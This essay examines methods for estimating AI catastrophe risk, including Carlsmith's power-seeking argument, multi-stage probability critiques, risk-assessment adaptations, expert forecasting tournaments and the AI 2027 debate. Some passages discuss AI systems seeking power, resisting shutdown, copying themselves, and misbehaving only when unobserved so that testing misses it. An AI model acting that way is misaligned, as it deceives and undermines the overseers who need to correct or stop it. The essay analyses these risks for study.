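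Carlsmith did a similar exercise and got totals from about 1%, with low values for the premises, to about 40%, with high ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He offered the numbers mainly to help people disagree productively.

Carlsmith's estimates also show how much the progress of the past five years should matter to someone who accepts the rest of his argument. Many people would now put the first premise close to 100%. If nothing else changes, that raises the total only from 5% to 8%. But his 40% for the third premise should probably change too, because it took into account that researchers might have 50 years to work on the problem. If they have five, safe systems are likely to be further behind.

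### Does splitting the claim lower the answer?

The main objection to this method is older than Carlsmith's report. Before the 2016 primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), Silver had listed six stages Trump needed to pass and given him a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky objected that the later chances should have been much higher, because if Trump passed five stages, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had first assumed. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that Silver may have been right to start with a low number. His likelier mistake was thinking that Trump would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

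Suppose a candidate must win six stages. There is a 20% chance that he is strong and wins each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and wins each stage 40% of the time. Before the race starts, his chance of winning any single stage is 50%, and multiplying that by itself for six stages gives 1.6%. But his chance of winning all six is 11%, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong. After five wins, his chance of winning the sixth is 87%.

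Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and Carlsmith estimated his premises that way. But Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argues that even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when they only imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's report lists this danger and two others. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. The conclusion can also be true even if some of the steps are false.

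Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Carlsmith had recognized the danger but not avoided it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably unsure about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

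Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he was trying to keep the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. But any bias that comes from using those six steps would affect his estimate too.

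Soares's own numbers are a better test, because he didn't try to make them match. He gave the three-step version 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. On the six-step version he got 69%. So doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by eight points, even though he was on guard against exactly this effect. (He thought that both totals were too low.)

### Splitting up survival instead

The same habit raises the estimated risk if someone instead splits up the requirements for avoiding disaster. In Soares's example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently in order to survive to 2070. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares used the figures to illustrate this kind of argument and didn't endorse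 them.

The next table gives every step a probability of 60%, which is close to the geometric average of Carlsmith's six.

| Number of steps | Chance of catastrophe if it needs every step | Chance of catastrophe if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 5% | 95% |

Two people who are equally unsure about everything can therefore end up at 5% and 95%, just because they chose different things to split.

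Carlsmith tried to deal with framing by restating his argument as six ways for things to go well. Any one of the six would be enough for survival, so the calculation is the same as the original, and Soares was right that restating it doesn't help. A reader who commented on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* noted that a 5% risk amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Another reviewer complained that Carlsmith should have asked whether humanity reaches a state in which a catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than whether it avoids one.

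Carlsmith responds to the survival argument by saying that humanity might not need everything on the list. A research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when something on the list is missing, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 53.5%. A similar correction applies to his own argument, since a disaster might happen even if some of the six premises are false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system might end up in use although nobody found it attractive. Carlsmith thinks such cases add little to the risk, while Soares thinks they add more.

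Using fewer steps has risks too, because it can hide assumptions. Someone who announces a 50% chance of catastrophe has also assumed that AI will become powerful, that people will use it and that they will fail to control it, but has given nobody a way to check those assumptions. People also sometimes forget to multiply the probabilities of separate steps. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right and each is 90% likely, it works only 35% of the time. Carlsmith's example of a claim that needs to be split into steps is that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

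Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in finding the steps that the outcome requires. If one hidden factor drives several of them, it should become a step itself. In Trump's case, that factor might be whether he is a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff or civilisation's general incompetence at handling such problems, but he hadn't yet built a version of the argument around them.

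### What were they disagreeing about?

Using the same six premises, Carlsmith estimates the risk at 5% and Soares at 69%. Soares's estimate fell by only eight points when he used six steps instead of three, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain most of the gap. They differ most on the third premise, to which Carlsmith assigns 40% and Soares 90%, and the fifth, to which they assign 40% and 95%. Together, these two differences make Soares's estimate more than five times as high as Carlsmith's, and the other four premises multiply it by about another two and a half.

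On the fifth premise, Soares thinks that few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so AI would probably progress past that range before anyone had a warning. He argues that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a deadly nanomachine doesn't have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith answers that technologies usually go through many poor versions as they improve. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic.

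They also disagree about what people would do after a warning. Soares points to COVID, which cost trillions of dollars, and predicts that governments still won't ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that nonetheless changed how countries treated nuclear power. But Carlsmith told Soares he was considering changing his probability for the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where people lose everything may overlap more than he had assumed.

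The multiplication led them to these two questions, but their arguments about them are conceptual.

### How engineers calculate disasters

Some industries calculate the risk of a disaster from its parts, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which developed in nuclear power and aerospace in the mid-twentieth century. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the nuclear industry's three levels of analysis. Analysts estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged, then how likely the containment is to fail and release radiation, and then how the release would affect people and the environment. Their numbers come from historical data, component tests and expert judgement.

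These calculations can go wrong in the same way as Silver's. Suppose a pipe breaks once in a thousand years of operation, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the pipe and both pumps fail together once in ten million years. If both pumps also depend on a power supply that fails one time in a thousand, all three fail together about once in 900,000 years. But an engineer can find the shared power supply by looking at the wiring, and can test the pumps. The industry also adds a deterministic analysis, which examines a limited set of accidents regardless of how probable they are.

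*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method doesn't transfer easily to AI. An analyst can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI can also fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate, and its behaviour changes with each round of training. The paper compares it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In the adapted method, assessors go through an AI's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

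The bands represent the uncertainty better than a figure like 5.1%, but they don't remove the underlying difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail.

### A risk with a record

Crime committed with AI's help is easier to model, because criminals have been doing most of it for years without AI. A team led from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. For capable ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized businesses without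 AI, they estimate

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is also a product of probabilities, one for each of the eleven steps an attack has to get through, such as breaking in, running malicious code, spreading through the network and copying the data out. Two of these steps are practically certain to succeed, and the other nine have probabilities between 50% and 90%. The chain is longer than Carlsmith's and just as sensitive to its inputs. The attack's chance of success is 0.1% with all nine probabilities at the low end of the team's ranges and 43% with all nine at the high end.

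The team, however, can check its answer against real-world evidence. At these values, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, which leaves each of its ten members with perhaps $150,000 after costs, a believable income for a skilled criminal. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at the same rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year in total. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. If the nine steps had made the chance of success ten times too low, this comparison would have looked wrong unless another error had cancelled it out.

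The records aren't good, though. One security company puts the average ransom at about $550,000, and another puts it at about $2.73 million. Two sources say that about 30% of victims pay, while a survey implies that more than half do. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and many victims keep quiet.

Evidence on the effect of AI is even scarcer. No data link an AI's score on a hacking test to the number of successful attacks, so the team asked 43 experts to estimate the effect. Nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and it also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario for comparison. In the models, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to lower them in the other two, which the team attributes partly to the simulated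 experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had.

The simulated experts' answers put annual losses in the ransomware scenario between $9 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range that leaves out the most extreme 5% at each end. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

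Carlsmith had no better information, but his range of 1% to 40% is narrower because a probability can't exceed 100% and no available data could have shown that his range was too narrow.

### Why loss of control is harder

Murray and colleagues point out that their method doesn't work for attacks that aren't already happening. Amateurs don't currently attack the control systems of uranium plants, for example, so the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by a factor for AI's help still gives zero. An analyst has to make up the starting values. Murray and colleagues say the field would need an entirely different approach for threats that nobody has thought of yet.

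Loss of control has the same problem. Ransomware gangs attack thousands of times a year, so their rate can be measured, but no AI has ever done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises therefore have no past rate. He cites the costs of Katrina, Chernobyl and COVID to show how much a trillion dollars is, but they don't help estimate how often an AI would cause that much damage.

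Expert judgement can fill some gaps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that the US nuclear regulator relies on it too. The paper predicts that tests of AI, and studies of how much AI helps people, will replace some of this judgement over time. But nuclear experts asked about an accident that has never happened can still draw on their experience of pumps failing and reactors shutting down, whereas nobody has comparable experience of an AI taking power from people.

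Better testing might not fill the gap either. An AI that seeks power might try to spread, whereas radioactive contamination, as Carlsmith says, does not. The more capable the AI is, the better it can predict which misbehaviour people would notice. Unlike the failure rate of a pump, the rate of dangerous incidents is therefore ambiguous. If it falls as AI improves, training may have made the AI safer, or the AI may have learned to misbehave only when people are unlikely to notice.

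### Does that leave only conceptual argument?

One commenter in a debate about forecasting methods accepted that data on past technologies can help predict how AI will spread through the economy, but saw no good alternative to conceptual thinking for estimating how likely AI is to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's report gives this view a good deal of support. The most important premises have no data behind them, so he and Soares could only argue about them. The list of premises can also omit something important without the arithmetic showing it. Carlsmith later granted that he had written too little in the report about the trade-offs facing an AI that wants power but isn't yet all-powerful. Such an AI might decide that trying to take power is too risky. That possibility could greatly lower the probability of the fourth or fifth premise, but someone had to think of it before it could affect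 the estimate.

Mathematicians have proved theorems about one part of the argument, the claim that AIs with many different goals would all have reasons to seek power. For example, suppose that an AI can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If its goals rank the four outcomes at random, it prefers to keep running three times out of four. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so this share of possible rankings isn't the probability that a trained AI would resist being switched off. Deriving that probability from the share would require an argument about training. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to results of this kind, including a theorem that Soares helped to prove.

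Still, the strong version of the view is wrong, because the arithmetic showed things that argument alone hadn't. Faster progress by itself moves Carlsmith's total by only three percentage points, and he and Soares differed mainly about two of the six premises. The arithmetic also shows that someone who gives each premise a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, must accept a risk of at least 53% and can't consistently call the danger remote.

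Cowen asked for models that people can inspect and test against data. Carlsmith's argument can be inspected. The ransomware model has been partly checked against data, and its baseline fits known ransom payments. Testing the estimate for the later steps of a loss of control would require some of the damage that the estimate is meant to help people avoid.

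## Do numbers inform or mislead the people who use them?

People who hear an estimate like Carlsmith's 5% rarely see the premises behind it, and they can read the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts, and say they themselves would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. They think that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. If so, the numbers only make the fears seem more authoritative.

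### The comparison with World3

Recht argues more broadly that computer forecasts of doom make a fear look objective. He cites a precedent from the environmental movement. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* presented a computer model called World3, which in Recht's view added charts to support Ehrlich's rough calculations. Recht hears the same argument today from people in the San Francisco Bay Area who say that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if this continues.

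He draws on two scholars of science and politics. Sheila Jasanoff calls such calculations "technologies of hubris" because they appear to offer control over uncertainty and turn a choice about values into a technical question that only certain experts may discuss. Daniel Sarewitz argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes, because two scientists who want to disagree can always ask for another experiment. Each side keeps its own forecast, and whoever holds power decides without using either one.

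The world didn't run out of food in the 1970s, so Ehrlich was wrong. World3's record is harder to judge. The model linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources, and its makers ran scenarios with different assumptions. It did not predict collapse by 2000, as Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, though many people remember it as a failed prediction of that. In the "standard run", industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to an article on the website Resilience.

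Researchers have since compared the scenarios with data several times. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* reports that in Turner's comparisons, the data most closely matched a scenario that ended in collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues' *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

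These results support the forecast less than they seem to. *Understanding Global Systems Today* fitted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012 but didn't assess the overshoot, because accurate data on the planet's physical limits didn't exist. Decades of agreement between the model and the data therefore mostly test the growth phase, and a model with much higher limits could have fitted those years about as well. The predicted collapse follows from the assumed limits, and its predicted date is only now arriving.

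Recht's comparison is a good warning about AI models, which can also match a trend for years without giving evidence about what happens after the trend ends. It doesn't show that the AI forecasts are wrong, since World3's main forecast hasn't clearly failed yet. It also shows that sceptics can misread a model as badly as believers can, because World3's sceptics remembered its set of scenarios as one date and dismissed the model when that date passed.

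Recht also argues that forecasts like *AI 2027* are "design documents". He says forecasters gather them from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and companies then spend trillions of dollars making them come true. He has a point, because a forecaster who repeats a company's plan hasn't shown any special understanding of AI when the company carries it out. But someone deciding how to prepare doesn't need the forecaster to have that understanding. If spending can shape the future as much as Recht says, a good summary of what the richest companies intend is a useful forecast.

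### Where could a probability of extinction come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor object more narrowly, to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, and don't mind people making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, so somebody has to be able to explain where the probability came from.

They consider three possible sources for a probability: past events, theory and personal judgement. An insurer can use the record of past car accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers have a theory as well as a record. They extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament,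 superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median superforecaster gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions gives little reason to trust their forecasts of rare events. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, that one would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if their questions covered probabilities of every size evenly, each would have to answer roughly a hundred million questions before the standard logarithmic score reliably showed who was better.

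The obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because nearly all of those questions concern events that aren't rare. A test made up of rare events could catch the error fairly quickly. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none would happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. However, nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the lack of precedents is still a problem.

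*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores and effects on the economy. They doubt that skill at predicting these milestones carries over to predicting extinction, and there is no evidence either way.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring also pushes estimates up, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The suspicion is plausible, but these reasons don't show how much to lower the estimates.

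### Uncertainty is not reassurance

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. One reader asked how they could be so sure if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed with them that a good policy should still help if the risk is negligible, but asked why it shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

It is a mistake, sometimes called the safe uncertainty fallacy, to argue that things will probably be fine because nobody can predict what AI will do. Ignorance makes it as hard to rule out a high risk as a low one. Suppose someone finds 0.1% and 10% equally believable as the chance of catastrophe. Their overall probability is the average, about 5%, which is half the high figure and fifty times the low one. Even if they give the high figure only one chance in ten of being right, the weighted average is about 1.1%, eleven times the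 low figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't need the fallacy to reach their conclusion. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, a political principle that doesn't depend on the risk being small. They also give reasons to think restrictions would make matters worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands leaves society dependent on one barrier, which fails if somebody steals a model. These reasons are also conceptual arguments about an uncertain future, and they are no more certain than the arguments for restriction.

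People can also make too much of a small chance. Some count extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs any sacrifice. If a loss were infinite, the expected loss would be infinite whether its chance was one in a billion or one in two, so there would be no point in estimating the probability.

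### The case for made-up numbers

Scott Alexander defended rough numbers long before he worked on *AI 2027*. His Slate Star Codex post *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) describes a student who refused to guess the chance that a computer would break down in the next month, because any number would be made up. Alexander replies that a made-up 5% still reflects the knowledge that computers don't break down very often, and that it is better than no estimate even if the true chance is 20%.

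Alexander's main example of how such a guess can beat intuition is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors say about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3% will calculate 20%. Even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%, which is still much closer to the truth than most doctors' answer.

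This works because the formula is correct and the doctor has to guess only one of its three inputs. In the *AI 2027* forecast, people disputed the formula itself, and if a formula is wrong, doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't fix the result. This objection doesn't refute the more modest claim in Alexander's essay. He suggests using the calculation as a second opinion, because it goes wrong in different ways from intuition, and he agrees that people should clearly label made-up numbers.

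Labels may not be enough, though. One of his readers pointed out that "a fairly small chance" suggests the speaker hasn't looked into the matter, while "a probability of 0.05" suggests they have. As an example of the harm this can do, a commenter on titotal's critique cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper politicians used in the 2010s to justify austerity across Europe. Critics later found that a spreadsheet error had left five of its twenty countries out of an average. People had given the number more weight than it deserved, and for some decisions they would have been better off without it.

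The AI Futures Project relies instead on transparency. On its website, it warns readers not to trust the model completely and lets them replace the group's guesses with their own. This is a real change since 1972. In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), a journalist recalls that he could not explore World3 himself when the book came out and had to wait twenty years. Letting readers change the guesses also partly answers Jasanoff's worry about shutting people out, at least for those who know which setting to change. Kokotajlo adds that a detailed model is appropriate only for someone who has first thought about simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible.

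One critic who had gone through the *AI 2027* code thought that the few assumptions that determined the date should have come first, along with tests showing what happens without them, but did not object to publishing such models. Lifland replied that more rigour would have taken much longer and probably wouldn't have changed the qualitative conclusion. He was partly right, since even the corrected model gave a chance of about 30% by the end of 2027, high enough to take seriously. But the critic's request would have taken little work, and it would have helped the readers least able to find the assumptions themselves.

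### When does the number matter?

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered titotal that people act on some forecast whether or not they write it down. This applies to governments too. A legislature that passes no AI law is betting that it can safely wait. But some bets depend on the probability much more than others.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of a deadly global catastrophe related to AI. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 5% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Suppose that such a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A government is considering strict licensing of AI developers, which would cost $200 billion and cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Licensing is then worth its cost if

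chance of catastrophe × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $200 billion,

which means a chance above 2%. The government is also considering a $10 billion programme to screen orders for synthetic DNA. This would save $15 billion by preventing ordinary outbreaks, and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one part in a thousand. (The costs and effects are invented for the example.)

| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Net benefit of licensing | Net benefit of screening |
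|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$200 billion | +$5 billion |
| 1% (slow progress) | −$100 billion | +$6 billion |
| 5% (rapid progress) | +$300 billion | +$10 billion |

An official can ignore the forecasters when deciding about screening, but a decision about licensing depends on whether progress will be slow or rapid, which timelines models are designed to estimate. It depends just as much on how far licensing would reduce the risk. If licensing cut the risk by a fiftieth instead of a tenth, the threshold would rise from 2% to 10%, and neither of the experts' figures would justify it.

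Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised the problem that a risk estimate may already assume people will take precautions. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because people would probably try to deflect it, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. To judge a policy, an official needs to know the risk without it. For AI, it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean, because companies already try to make their AI controllable for customers who want products that follow instructions. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore be assuming different precautions.

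### Ranges, scenarios and robust plans

Some people want to keep the numbers but make them less precise. In the debate over *AI 2027*, one commenter suggested that if 40 and 50 both feel about right as the median of a parameter, and no reason favours either, the forecaster should report the whole range. This leaves the median open, whereas a wide spread around 45 still fixes it. The range can still exclude some values. For example, the commenter thought AI is moving too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable median for AGI.

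A range describes weak evidence more accurately than a single number, but it can leave a decision open. In the licensing example, an official who knows only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5% has no single answer. One rule is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret. Licensing wastes $100 billion if the chance is 1%, and going without it loses $300 billion if the chance is 5%, so this rule favours licensing. Someone who puts the burden of proof on restrictions would require a benefit at every point in the range, and so would reject licensing. The official no longer has to pretend to know the probability, but has to defend the choice of rule.

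Others describe several possible futures without choosing among them. The economist Anton Korinek gave the US Senate three scenarios for AI's effect on work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote several scenarios for policymakers because reports about AI's capabilities conflict. Readers are less likely to mistake one story for the forecast, as many did with *AI 2027*, if they are given several. But a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for each, and without probabilities it may prepare for the most vivid one. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps some advantages of both approaches by giving separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress.

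Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they again argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want stronger justification for measures that act before anyone has demonstrated a harm, restrict people who aren't causing it, or bypass normal lawmaking.

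This approach has produced some agreement between people with very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project rejects most of Narayanan and Kapoor's views, including their prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written by members of both camps, finds that their policy priorities largely converge.

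But some choices have no robust option. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this about openly released models, which would spread defensive tools widely if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting such releases for now and being ready to change course. That is reasonable if superintelligence is unlikely or will give plenty of warning, so their advice also depends on a forecast, though not a numerical one. Career choices can pose the same problem. Someone who expects AGI in three years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert. A compromise could be a poor plan in either case.

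### What did *AI 2027* change?

*AI 2027* reached people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. In February 2025, two months before it came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In a later interview he didn't reject the idea of a pause outright, but asked whether China would slow down too. Some people in the AI safety community counted that as an achievement. Others thought many readers had taken the story as a warning about losing a race with China, which might encourage governments to speed up.

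None of this shows that the scenario influenced a particular government decision. When the Trump administration began to reconsider AI safety in 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the shift to a new frontier model. The forecast may have made some officials readier to take that model seriously, but that is hard to tell from outside the administration. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2040*, which recommends a verified deal between the United States and China to slow development. Kokotajlo told Axios that it's still worth recommending the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

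The effect on funding is easier to trace, though small. In a post copied on the wiki page *AI Futures Project*, Alexander announces a $30,000 grant to help a team at the Centre for Future Generations explain AGI scenarios to EU policymakers, and says that the American reception of *AI 2027* encouraged it. With companies, the clearest influence is theirs on the scenario, which drew on their stated plans.

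The evidence about private decisions, such as the life choices that worried titotal, is anecdotal. A defender of *AI 2027* who works on AI governance looked for examples and discussed people who saved less or put off having children, which the defender thought were reasonable hedges against the chance of AGI. Short timelines had also influenced the career choices of some of the defender's colleagues, but the defender knew of none who had acted on *AI 2027* alone. These hedges are less drastic than dropping every long-term plan, but they still have drawbacks. Putting off children is harder to reverse than saving too little for three years, because people who wait too long may not be able to have them.

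## Have explicit forecasts settled any disagreement?

People who build models often say that putting a disagreement into numbers helps resolve it, because the two sides can find out which question divides them and then wait for the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice on AI risk. Both times, participants argued for weeks or months and their estimates hardly moved.

### The 2022 tournament

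The institute's 2022 tournament produced the two estimates of extinction by AI that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Between June and October they answered questions about the next two years, 2030 and the rest of the century, and refined their answers in teams. They could win money for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the institute also rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say.

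According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. But people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general, and arguments about AI wouldn't change that part.

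Few people changed their minds, and some participants blame the format. The discussion took place in comment threads, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. Another thought the organisers should have limited the discussion to a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

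Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest confirmation bias as another explanation. People who weighed all the evidence evenly should have moved towards each other, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views might not, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were. The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of this bias, because someone who expects AI to be harmless until it becomes far more capable would make the same ones.

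The numbers may also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament didn't test this.

### Eight weeks with the other side

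In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours each person spent | 80 | 31 |
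| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's five-point drop may overstate progress towards agreement, because three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

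Beliefs shift slowly in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and they looked for ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

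Good cruxes are rare because two people who agree on how likely a finding is cannot expect it to bring their estimates closer on average. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find these abilities. The worried person would move to 35% if they do and 10% if they don't. The sceptic would move to 1.4% or 0.4%. Weighted by their chances, each person's two possible estimates must average to their current one, or that person should already have changed their mind. The gap therefore has a 60% chance of widening to 33.6 points and a 40% chance of narrowing to 9.6, for an average of 24 points, the same as now.

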